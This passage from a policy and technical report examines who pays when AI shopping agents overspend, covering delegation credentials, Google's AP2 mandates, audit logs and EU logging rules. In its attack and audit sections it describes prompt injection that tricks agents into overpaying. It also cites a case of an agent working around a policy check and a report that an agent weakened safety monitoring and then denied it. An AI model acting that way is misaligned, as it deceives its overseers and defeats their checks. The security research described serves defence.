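Regulators could settle some of these questions without a new law. The CFPB could add an AI agent to the examples in its commentary, alongside the relative and the co-worker, or state that the rule does not apply to software. It could also say who "initiates" a payment when a web page hijacks an agent. Some participants in the association's discussions wanted regulators to wait, because an early answer might become permanent and discourage better products. Until regulators answer, banks will decide most of these disputes themselves.

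### Who each side thinks should pay

Banks expect customers to call them whenever an agent makes a mistake, whoever is legally responsible. They worry about the cost of handling these disputes and about not being able to see why another company's agent acted as it did. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new laws are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks, much as card network rules do now.

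One participant in the association's discussions proposed a dispute system modelled on credit reporting that would let users request the data behind an agent's decision. That data would help the woman with the $900 ticket. But credit bureaus often verified a debt only by asking the lender to repeat it, so an agent's provider would need to produce the original instruction, not just confirm that the purchase was valid. Another participant proposed state licences, with bonds to cover consumers' losses. The association notes that money transmitters can spend $1 million and two years getting licences across the country, which a large AI company could afford more easily than a start-up.

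A merchant, such as the airline, can fairly say that it supplied exactly what the agent ordered. Large merchants may be able to make agent providers accept the risk by contract, but Goodwin expects small ones to lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks may also face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Payment processors have a similar interest in avoiding chargebacks, because they pay when a merchant can't.

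Providers have a reasonable case when the user's instructions were vague, because she knew what she wanted and could have said so. If providers had to refund every choice a user regretted, they would have to charge everyone more. Goodwin advises providers to set limits on amounts, merchants and timing, save proof of what the user approved, and ask again before unusual purchases. The firm acknowledges that asking users to review the terms of every purchase would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive, since people use an agent to avoid that work.

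The strongest argument for the consumer is that she can't inspect the agent or negotiate its terms. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the banks' discussions, but the white paper does not attribute views to individual participants. The association credits the 1978 law on electronic payments with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. Users may need similar confidence before they let software spend their money. Pizzolato (2026) reported in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* that Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial superintendent, wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as more people use AI.

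A New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Under that rule, the provider would pay for the $900 ticket, but not necessarily for the missed connection, which broke no stated instruction. Proof of the original instruction would also become very valuable to both sides.

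Busch asks EU lawmakers to clarify how consumers, agent providers and traders should share these losses, but does not propose a split. The paper focuses on preventing the losses. Busch suggests that agents might need a person's confirmation for purchases above a certain price or of certain products, and that the law should protect agents from manipulation as it protects people from deceptive website designs. Busch also suggests stronger design requirements for agents that buy without a final human check. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, though Busch alone is responsible for the paper's contents.

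### Prevention, evidence and money

The parties disagree partly because each focuses on a different part of the problem. Merchants say they could not have prevented the error, banks say they cannot see what the user authorised, and providers say they cannot afford to refund every purchase a user regrets.

| | Could it have prevented the $900 purchase? | What evidence does it hold? | Can it carry the loss? |
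|---|---|---|---|
| User | yes, by approving each purchase | her instruction, if she kept a copy | often with difficulty |
| Agent provider | yes, by comparing the price with her limit | usually the instruction and the agent's steps | yes, if large or insured |
| Airline | only if someone told it the limit | the order and the fare terms | usually, and it may be able to resell the seat |
| Bank | yes, if the agent's card had a $400 cap | the amount, the merchant and the time | yes, but it will pass on the cost |

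When a user sets a clear spending limit, the provider can usually prevent the error most cheaply. An ordinary program can check whether $900 is more than $400 before the agent pays, even if the AI model has misinterpreted the request. Calabresi's reasoning therefore favours the New York attorney's position. The argument is weaker for the short connection, because the provider would have to anticipate every unstated preference. It is also weaker for someone who builds her own agent from free software, since there may be no company operating it.

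Suppose a provider must refund whatever its agents spend beyond a clear limit. If the agents make one million purchases a year and one in 2,000 exceeds the limit by an average of $500, the 500 refunds would cost $250,000, or 25 cents per purchase. If users also falsely claimed a $500 excess on 1% of purchases and the provider could not disprove any of these claims, it would pay another $5 million, or $5 per purchase, which is 20 times the cost of the agents' real mistakes.

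The provider could therefore save far more money with better evidence than with better software. But the provider keeps the evidence and would also have to pay the refund, so it has a reason to lose or reinterpret an inconvenient instruction. The woman may remember typing "under $400" while the provider's log records "around $400 if possible". Her bank receives neither version and can see only that someone paid an airline $900.

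## Delegation credentials and what they can prove

A delegation credential is a signed digital record that a principal has allowed a particular agent to do particular things. If the woman and the provider disagree about whether she set a $400 limit, a credential that she signed before the purchase and that states the limit could settle the dispute. Some designs also let a bank or an airline refuse a purchase that exceeds the limit, which can avoid the dispute altogether.

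### From the instruction to the check

Most designs follow roughly the same steps:

1. The woman logs in or unlocks her phone, which establishes who she is.
2. The agent, or the company that runs it, supplies an identifier and usually a public key.
3. Software turns her instruction into a scope, such as one ticket for up to $400 from any of three airlines.
4. She approves the scope on a screen, and software signs it together with the agent's identifier and an expiry date.
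5. The agent presents the credential to the airline and uses its own private key to prove that it is the agent the credential names.
6. The airline checks the signatures, the expiry date and the scope. It may also ask a server whether she has revoked the credential.

A thief who copies such a credential can't use it without the agent's key, and can't raise the limit without invalidating the signature. But the third step happens before anyone signs. If the software writes $4,000 and she approves it without reading, every later check will succeed.

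### Three tokens for one delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend two standards that already support much of online login. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf, for example when a calendar app reads someone's flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is. The proposal uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

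- The user's ID token comes from the company that handles her login and identifies her.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, contains references to the other two, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and any limits on what the agent may do.

A shop that trusts the login company can use the three tokens to check that this agent acts for this user. The agent's description can also prevent mistakes. For example, if the description shows that a doctor's agent handles only text, and the agent opens a patient's file that includes a video, the medical portal could warn that a person needs to watch it.

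Scope is the hardest part to write. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a list of folders the agent may open. Ordinary software can enforce a list of folders even if someone has tricked the AI model. It can't reliably enforce a phrase like "private emails", because the meaning depends on context. South and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI model translate the user's words into formal rules for her to review, and they leave testing the translation's reliability to future work. The review helps only if she can understand the rules. Asking her to confirm each risky action is simpler, but people who get too many requests start approving them without looking.

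The proposal also requires the user to sign the delegation token. Most people who log in with a password have no signing key, so a company's software would probably hold one for them.

### Naming the agent beside the user

When an agent uses the woman's login, the airline's records show only her. OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, offers a modest remedy called the "act" claim, short for actor. The agent sends the login server her token and its own. The server returns a new token that names her in its main entry and the agent in its "act" entry, so the airline can record both.

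If the travel agent passes the hotel booking to a second agent, the server can nest one "act" entry inside another. Under the standard, the hotel considers only the user and the current agent when it decides what to allow, and earlier agents are listed only for information. The chain can help an investigator identify which agents handled a booking, but it does not limit what the second agent may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes newer credentials that an agent can narrow but never widen when it passes them on. For example, a travel agent that may spend $400 could authorize the second agent to spend $150 but not $500.

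The "act" claim shows whether the woman or her agent placed an order, if the agent used its own identity. An agent with her password can still log in as her. The claim is also weak evidence of what she wanted, because the login server rather than the woman signs the token, and the scope is often no more specific than permission to make bookings.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

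Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, ties the permission to the contents of a purchase. Google published it in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was handing the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry had still not resolved how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

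AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two linked records. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money what it may pay. Each mandate can be open, with limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, for one specific order. If the woman is present, she approves the closed mandates and sees the flight and the price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is at work, the process is longer:

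1. The agent drafts open mandates, and a screen that the AI model does not control shows them to her.
2. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key.
3. The agent chooses a ticket, and the airline signs the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that both contain a hash of the airline's order.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds her card, compares the payment with her limits before releasing a payment token.
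6. The airline compares the order with the limits in the Checkout Mandate, and then the airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The hash stops the agent from using approval for a $310 ticket to buy a different one. If the ticket costs $900 and her limit is $400, the credential provider must refuse to pay. The overspending that caused the dispute should never happen if everyone follows the protocol.

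However, the airline may never learn about the $400 limit. AP2 puts price limits in the Payment Mandate, while the Checkout Mandate's standard conditions cover only the permitted shops and items. An airline that doesn't know the limit can't use it to raise a $310 fare to $399. But if the credential provider fails to check the limit and a $900 order goes through, she can't easily argue that the airline should have recognised the order as a mistake.

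AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to sign a user's approval. In the first, a bank or another issuer gives her a digital credential, and an app she controls signs with the credential's key. In the second, the agent's provider shows her the mandate on its own screen and signs with the provider's key. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how an online shopping standard uses AP2, the shop looks up the provider's key in the provider's own profile. Either signature can be valid, but the second proves only that the provider recorded her consent.

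### A cheap flight with no refund condition

Suppose she tells the agent, "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon in March, under $400. I might have to cancel." The agent drafts these limits, and she approves them on her phone.

| Condition | What the mandate allows | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | up to $400 | the credential provider |
| Seller | three named airlines | the airline and the credential provider |
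| Card | her usual credit card | the credential provider |
| Payment date | before 10 March | the credential provider |
| Refunds | no condition | nobody |

The agent finds a non-refundable ticket for $310 and a refundable one for $385, and buys the first. Every check succeeds. A week later she cancels the trip and loses $310.

"Cheap" was ambiguous. The refundable ticket costs $75 more but is fully refunded if she cancels, so on average it is cheaper if the chance of cancelling is above about 20%. An agent that took her second sentence into account might have asked how likely she was to cancel.

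The signed records would help the provider in a dispute because they show that she approved limits without a refund condition and that the agent stayed within them. The airline's signed order may also include the fare rules, since AP2's sample order includes a return policy. But her remark about cancelling appears only in her conversation with the agent, so the mandate accurately records what she approved but omits part of what she asked for.

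The version 0.2 documentation defines ten types of condition, none of which concerns refunds. Developers can add new types, but a shop that does not recognise a condition must treat it as unmet, and can then ask the user to approve the order herself. This precaution is sensible, but an agent that insisted on refundable tickets would have to interrupt her often until most airlines supported the new condition. AP2 also lets a mandate specify acceptable products by their identifiers, so the agent could list only refundable tickets. That works well for shoes, but an airline may withdraw or reprice a fare within the hour.

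Even the price limit can be misread. The documentation defines it in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example. If one company's software writes 40,000 to mean $400 and another's reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend up to $40,000.

### Authority at the moment of payment

A credential records what someone allowed when she signed it, but she may change her mind before the agent acts. An expiry date limits the problem. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, but an agent waiting for a fare to fall may need several weeks. AP2 also recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates. The shop's standard checks do not include whether a mandate has been cancelled, so a user who cancels one has to rely on the agent's software to stop.

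In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the Authority Protocol, which checks for changes in authority just before each payment. They are executives of ChainIT, the company selling it. When an agent proposes a payment, the system checks whether the agent's principal still has the authority to allow it and whether the agent's own permission covers it. The system then reserves the amount against the agent's budget and issues a permission for that exact payment. This permission expires quickly, and the payment system can use it only once.

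The reservation prevents two orders from spending the same money. Suppose an office agent has $1,000 left and places two $700 orders at the same time. If both orders are checked against the full $1,000, both go through and the agent spends $1,400. If the first order reserves $700, only $300 is left for the second, which fails. In AP2, the agent's own software has to avoid approving overlapping purchases. Payment companies may reject duplicates, but they do not have to.

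For low-risk payments, the Authority Protocol can rely on a recent copy of the agent's status, while high-risk payments may need a live check. If the recipient is new or the amount is unusually large, a person must approve the exact transaction with a biometric check. These controls work only where the payment system enforces them, so an agent that also has the company's ordinary card number can avoid them by paying with that number.

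Revocation is also harder when several agents share a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a sub-agent may continue after the first agent has changed its plan, and that a retry may repeat a payment whose outcome is unknown. The survey describes one system that maps who authorised whom. Under that system, if a husband and wife use the same travel agent and the wife withdraws her permission, the agent keeps access to the shared booking account as long as the husband's permission independently allows it. This is convenient for the husband, but the wife may wrongly believe she has stopped the agent.

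### Seven disputes

A credential is most useful when the dispute is about something the parties wrote down before the purchase.

| Dispute | What the credential can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | which key signed, and what that key could approve | who used the key |
| Exceeded limit | that the purchase broke the signed limit, and which company should have refused it | who pays, and whether the signed limit matched her instruction |
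| Manipulated agent | the most the agent was allowed to spend | whether she should pay for a bad purchase within the limit |
| Ambiguous instruction | the wording she approved | what she meant, and what the agent left out |
| Sub-agent's error | which agents took part, if each one used its own identity | which agent caused the error, and whether its instructions were clear |
| Late revocation | when the permission began and was due to expire | when she cancelled, and when the shop could have known |
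| False denial | that her key approved this exact order, if she was present | whether someone else used her phone, or whether she understood a broad permission |

A stolen agent key is less dangerous than a stolen user key. In AP2, someone who steals the agent's key can spend only within mandates the user has already approved, but someone who can sign as the user can create new mandates.

The AP2 specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, and it does not define how card networks should use the mandates to resolve a complaint.

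### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. The signed limits are meant to cap the damage. If a malicious listing tricks the agent into paying $395 for a $200 ticket, the purchase falls within a $400 limit and the woman loses $195. Without the limit, she might have lost much more.

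Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses in version 0.2. They divided a purchase into five phases, from creating the keys to storing the records, and considered five ways to arrange the companies and agents involved. They identified 48 threats, eight of which scored "high" in at least one arrangement on a standard scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built their own testbed and demonstrated five attacks on it, which together covered all eight high-risk threats.

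They assumed that attackers could not forge a signature and that companies followed AP2's rules for constructing mandates. An attacker can instead change product information, a software tool's results or messages between agents. The agent then writes the false information into a mandate, which someone validly signs. Earlier researchers had found similar problems in version 0.1. According to Aviv and colleagues, one team used malicious content to change an agent's product rankings and leak user data, and another found ways to reuse mandates. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

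These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but a commercial service might have protections that the testbed lacked. The number of threats also does not indicate how often an attack would succeed, since one common weakness could cause more losses than the other 47 combined.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws in the rules themselves. It translated AP2 and three other protocols into a form that Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, could analyse. Tamarin tries to prove that a statement such as "if the seller delivered the service, someone had already paid for that service" holds even when an attacker can read, change, block and repeat messages. If the statement can fail, Tamarin may produce a sequence of steps that breaks it.

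Of the study's 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibration tests and 40 were new inconsistencies in the four protocols. The researchers confirmed ten representative ones with working code or detailed traces. For each failure they kept, they added the missing rule to their model and checked that the statement that had failed now held, which suggests that better specifications can fix many of these flaws. The protocols already handle real money, and one of them, x402, had more than 75 million reported transactions in a recent 30-day period.

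Jiang and colleagues conclude that every step of a purchase can be valid on its own while the whole purchase departs from what the user authorised. In a dispute, an airline, a wallet provider and a payment processor could each honestly report that their checks succeeded, even though the woman never wanted the ticket.

### A defence for the user or a case against her

If the woman had signed a credential with a $400 limit, she could have shown that the agent's $900 ticket exceeded it without relying on her memory or the provider's log. A bank that received the limit could no longer say that it had no way of knowing her instructions, although the law on overspending would not automatically change.

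Banks may soon receive more of this information. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, has released a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer authorised.

The same record could become a presumption against her, so a broad credential can leave her worse off than having none. Suppose the provider's approval screen suggests a limit of $1,000 at any travel site and she taps "Agree", even though she has told the agent to spend less than $400. The $900 ticket is then within the credential's scope. A bank employee who might otherwise have considered her account of the conversation may see no need to when a valid mandate is on the screen.

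Providers have reasons to set broad limits, because broad limits lead to fewer interruptions, fewer failed purchases and fewer agent mistakes that count as breaches. If the user won't be present for the purchase, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy, and she must confirm it. This helps if the screen shows one clear sentence rather than two pages of conditions.

The risk is greater when the provider holds the signing key. In a dispute with the user, the provider would rely on its own signature to prove that she consented. AP2 requires the provider to keep its agent from using the key without going through the approval screen, but the user cannot check that the provider did so. Horizon's records had a similar weakness, because Fujitsu staff could enter transactions that seemed to come from a branch. The provider could reduce the doubt by sending the user a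 copy of each mandate as soon as it is signed, to an app or email account that the provider does not control.

Merchants and providers also have a strong case for relying on credentials. If a customer saw the exact flight and price and approved them with her fingerprint, any later denial is probably false or mistaken.

Suppose the hypothetical provider from the last section, which faced 500 real breaches and 10,000 false claims a year at $500 each, now rejects every claim where the purchase falls within the signed limit. It defeats all 10,000 false claims and saves $5 million. But if the signed limit was broader than what the user had asked for in 100 of the 500 real cases, the provider rejects those claims too, and 100 honest people lose a total of $50,000.

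Looking only at the totals, the provider would readily accept that result, but it could afford to look more closely. Comparing the original conversation with the mandate in all 10,100 rejected claims, at $60 each, would cost $606,000 and leave about $4.4 million of the savings. A valid credential therefore gives the provider good reason to expect some explanation from the user, but it hardly justifies refusing to investigate.

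How much weight a credential deserves also depends on its type. A closed mandate for one flight, signed with her own key, is strong evidence that someone with access to her phone approved that flight. An open mandate for any trip under $1,000, signed with the provider's key, is much weaker evidence that she wanted this particular trip. If a card network treated both as proof of authorisation, providers would have a reason to use the second type, because it is easier to obtain and causes them fewer disputes.

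### What the checks reveal

A credential can reveal a lot about a person's plans. If a mandate lists three airlines, each could learn that the person was considering the other two. AP2 requires agents to hide details that a company doesn't need, so each airline sees its own name and meaningless strings in place of the others. Software can also add false entries to hide the list's length. The payment companies receive the price but not necessarily the contents of the order.

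A hash alone may not keep an order secret. If only a few thousand orders are plausible, someone could hash each one until they find a match. AP2 therefore requires the software to include some randomness in what it hashes.

These protections weaken when one company has several roles. AP2 allows a single company to run the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, which could let it see the conversation, the purchase and the card. A Payment Mandate may also include information that the approval screen collected to assess fraud risk.

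A dispute can reveal even more, because a man may have to show his bank which medicine he wanted in order to prove that an agent bought the wrong one. Revocation checks also reduce his privacy if every shop asks the same server whether his permission is still valid, since that server can learn where and when he shops. South and colleagues note that credentials which a shop can verify without contacting a central login company reduce this kind of tracking, but that revoking them on a large scale takes more effort. A shop that checks less often protects his privacy but risks accepting a permission he has already cancelled.

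### People without a digital identity

The strongest credentials require the user to have a digital identity. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that industry groups see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in AI agents. People without the right identity documents or a suitable phone may be unable to use these wallets.

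People without an existing credential could still use an agent through AP2's other model, in which the provider signs instead. The people with the least access to digital identity would then depend most on evidence that the provider controls. South and colleagues also allow a delegation to rest on something as simple as an email account, which would include more people but is weaker proof of who gave the permission.

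People who rely on a relative face a different problem. If a daughter manages her father's phone and approves his purchases with her own fingerprint, the credential will name him as the person who agreed. When he later denies a purchase, the record will contradict him even if he is telling the truth. A more accurate credential would name the daughter as acting for her father. The "act" claim could already do this, because it can identify a person as well as software.

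## Audit trails for AI agents

A signed credential can show what a user allowed an agent to do. To find out what the agent did, the user needs an audit trail, which is a stored record of each action with its time, the person or software that took it, and the authority for it. Many services create what *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls "a black hole for accountability" by recording the agent's actions as the user's own, so their records don't show which of them acted.

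### Two entries for one ticket

Suppose the agent buys the $900 ticket after she asked for one under $400. Both entries below describe that purchase accurately.

| | Entry that hides the agent | Entry that names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 10:02 | 4 March, 10:02 |
| Account | customer 20817 | customer 20817 |
| Who acted | blank | travel agent, version 4.2, session 81c |
| Permission used | blank | mandate 5531: one ticket, up to $400 |
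| Instruction | blank | "Book me a flight for under $400" |
| What the agent had read | blank | saved copy of the airline's fare page |
| Action | bought a ticket for $900 | bought a ticket for $900 |
| Result | payment accepted | payment accepted, ticket issued |

With the first entry, she can't show that she didn't click the button herself. The second entry shows that the agent exceeded her limit, and the saved page may show whether the agent misread the price or the page was deceptive. Only the agent's provider can write the second entry in full, because the airline never receives her instruction.

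A useful trail also includes failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it. Similarly, an agent that bought the $900 ticket after a $380 one sold out made a different mistake from one that never looked for a cheaper fare.

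Standards don't yet guarantee this much detail. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A purchase log could presumably meet that minimum without giving the price.

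### Making a log hard to alter

A provider that expects a dispute might be tempted to change "under $400" to "around $400". Several techniques make this harder, and a provider can combine them:

1. The provider's software computes a hash of the first entry, puts that hash into the second entry, hashes the second entry and continues in the same way. This is a hash chain.
2. The software signs the entries with the provider's key.
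3. Every hour, say, it sends the latest hash to an outside witness, such as a timestamping service, which records when it arrived.
4. The airline signs its own receipt for the order and sends it to the customer.

If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry. But the provider can recalculate every later hash and sign them again, so the first two steps mainly stop people who don't control the system. The third step also constrains the provider, because the rewritten chain won't match the hash the witness holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log run entirely by the operator still requires people to trust the operator. The witness needs only the hash, so the conversation can stay private.

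*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) develops the fourth step. Each service an agent contacts would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public log that independent witnesses also sign. The owner could then reconstruct much of what the agent did without trusting the agent or the company running it. Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids participating services, that a service could collude with the company, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The last problem is smaller for purchases because shops already send order confirmations, although the agent may choose which email address they go to.

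### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including anything false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages to and from the AI model and writes the log. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

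Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one action at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost actions for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

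The researchers propose a second log, written outside the harness, that records everything sent to and from the model and every program that runs. A script compares the two logs and reports whatever appears in only one. On runs with a model the researchers had not used before, the script caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks were coding jobs that took at most seven minutes, so the method may do worse on travel planning that lasts a week.

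The second log has to cover actions as well as conversation. In another test, the harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own log. The record of the model's messages also contained the false result, but the record of the programs that were run showed it was false in all 11 cases. For a plane ticket, the airline's order and the bank's payment record document the action. They can establish that the ticket cost $900, but not what she asked for.

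Zhao works through an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, the approval server and the mail system keep separate logs. For one email, the agent's log records an employee clicking "confirm", but the complete server log contains no approval. That email broke the firm's policy, although the logs can't show what the employee meant by clicking. Later, the mail system lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. Every signature is valid, but nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its usual path, its log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

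### The agent's own explanation

When a customer asks an AI agent why it bought a ticket, the model generates a new answer, which may not match what led to the purchase. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can omit the stored memory, document or tool result that influenced the agent. An investigator may then blame the user's instruction when the cause was text from an untrusted website. An agent's account can also be false. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it.

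The agent's explanation may still help an investigator decide where to look. If the explanation is that the fare page listed $390, the investigator can check the saved page. Without that check, the provider is only repeating its own product's output.

AI reviewers don't reliably make this distinction either. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label which evidence in the logs came from something other than the agent's own statements. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. A provider that uses AI to decide disputes could therefore mistake its agent's confident summary for proof.

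### Whether investigators can find the cause

Experiments suggest that logs help a great deal but often aren't enough to find the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study that used failure logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs and recorded what each agent received and produced. They then removed parts of the record to measure the effect.

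| What the investigating AI model received | Found the responsible agent | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Record without the agents' inputs and the system's set-up | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, but not the correct answer to the task | 59% | 26% |

The last row is closest to a consumer dispute, because the correct answer to a travel request is the ticket the customer wanted, and she and the provider disagree about which ticket that was. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But human experts also disagreed on some initial judgements, particularly about the decisive step, so some of the difficulty comes from the question itself.

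Tracing text to an agent is much harder when the names are missing. Nian and colleagues report a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that investigators can still attribute it after someone has removed the labels. The method identified the right agent 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. That could give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable a basis for deciding who pays.

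*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) observes that someone harmed by a stranger's agent can't trace it to its operator without logs that the AI company holds. The paper proposes planting a distinctive marker in what the agent reads, so that the company could search its records for that marker.

These studies mostly examine which part of an AI system failed, and don't test whether investigators can tell a user's mistake from an agent's, or an honest denial from a false one. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, suggests sorting actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started itself and those nobody can classify. The last category is needed because an AI model can respond differently to the same inputs, so even a complete log may fit more than one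 explanation.

The $900 ticket is an easier case than most of those in the experiments, because a reviewer only has to compare the price with the limit and doesn't need to know which step went wrong. If the customer had asked for "a sensible flight", the reviewer would have to judge the agent's reasoning, and the experiments give little reason to trust that judgment.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

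The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the same of organisations that use these systems.

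These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

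An ordinary shopping agent probably falls into neither group. An agent that rejects job applicants would fall into the first, but even then Article 12 doesn't require the log to record the user, the instruction or the permission. The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Two technical standards on logging were still unfinished in September 2026.

Six months is also short for a payment dispute. EU customers have 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and this limit may be extended to 18. A provider could comply with the AI Act and delete the log after six months, while the customer still had time to report the payment. Financial institutions may have to keep logs longer under financial services rules.

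Home use of agents leaves a separate gap in audit trails. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts individuals from users' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. That is reasonable, since few families could manage an audit log. But if someone runs free software on their own laptop, the only log may be one they can edit, which gives a bank little reason to believe it.

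### The right to see the log

The AI Act's logging rules don't entitle the customer to a copy of the logs. Her better option in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. A company can take two more months if the request is complex. Her instructions and purchases are clearly her personal data, but a provider may dispute that the agent's internal steps are.

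The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right fairly broadly. In 2023 it held that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but usually not which employees had done so. It also held that year that a patient could get a free copy of his dental records even if he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. By the same reasoning, the woman could request the agent's log to prepare her dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make requests like hers riskier.

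The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR right of access. Californians can ask many companies for their personal information, but a company has 45 days to answer and can extend that to 90, by which time a bank dispute may be over. A small business whose agent overspends can't use the GDPR right to get the business's own data, because only individuals have that right.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

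An AI agent's log that is detailed enough to settle a dispute over a $900 ticket may also contain the customer's emails, calendar and questions about an illness. Keeping the log for 18 months leaves more for hackers, or for lawyers in a divorce case, to find. Sending all of it to her bank would often reveal so much that she would rather lose the $900.

Most disputes need only a small part of the audit trail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI incident reports include redacted logs first, with fuller logs available to investigators if necessary. In the ticket dispute, records of the instruction, the permission, the fare page and the order might be enough. The customer should see the unredacted version, because otherwise the provider alone decides what is relevant.

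*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that lets a provider erase an old conversation and still prove that the rest of the log is intact. The log encrypts the contents of each entry and keeps the hashes separately, so the chain of hashes still passes its check after the erasure. Nobody can recover an erased instruction, so the provider should wait until the time for disputes has passed.

Providers also have secrets, such as the hidden instructions that shape an agent's behaviour. A competitor could buy one ticket, complain about it and ask for everything. But the customer would need to know if those instructions made the agent prefer airlines that pay a commission. In a 2025 case about a similar conflict over credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.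 This is a sensible compromise for large claims, but it costs too much for a dispute over a plane ticket.

The cost of storage is a much weaker excuse for not keeping logs. *AUDITA* (2026), which tests a logging system for groups of agents, reports an overhead of 118 kilobytes for a complete incident. If a provider handled one million purchases a year and each needed that much, 18 months of logs would take up 177 gigabytes and cost less than $4 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Even if saved web pages made the logs a thousand times larger, storage would add about 4 cents to each purchase. Logging also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checked and recorded each action in a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Having an employee read a log costs far more, perhaps the $60 assumed in earlier examples.

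### From denial to correction

The table shows how a dispute over the $900 ticket could proceed. It combines existing steps with proposals from the literature and some further suggestions.

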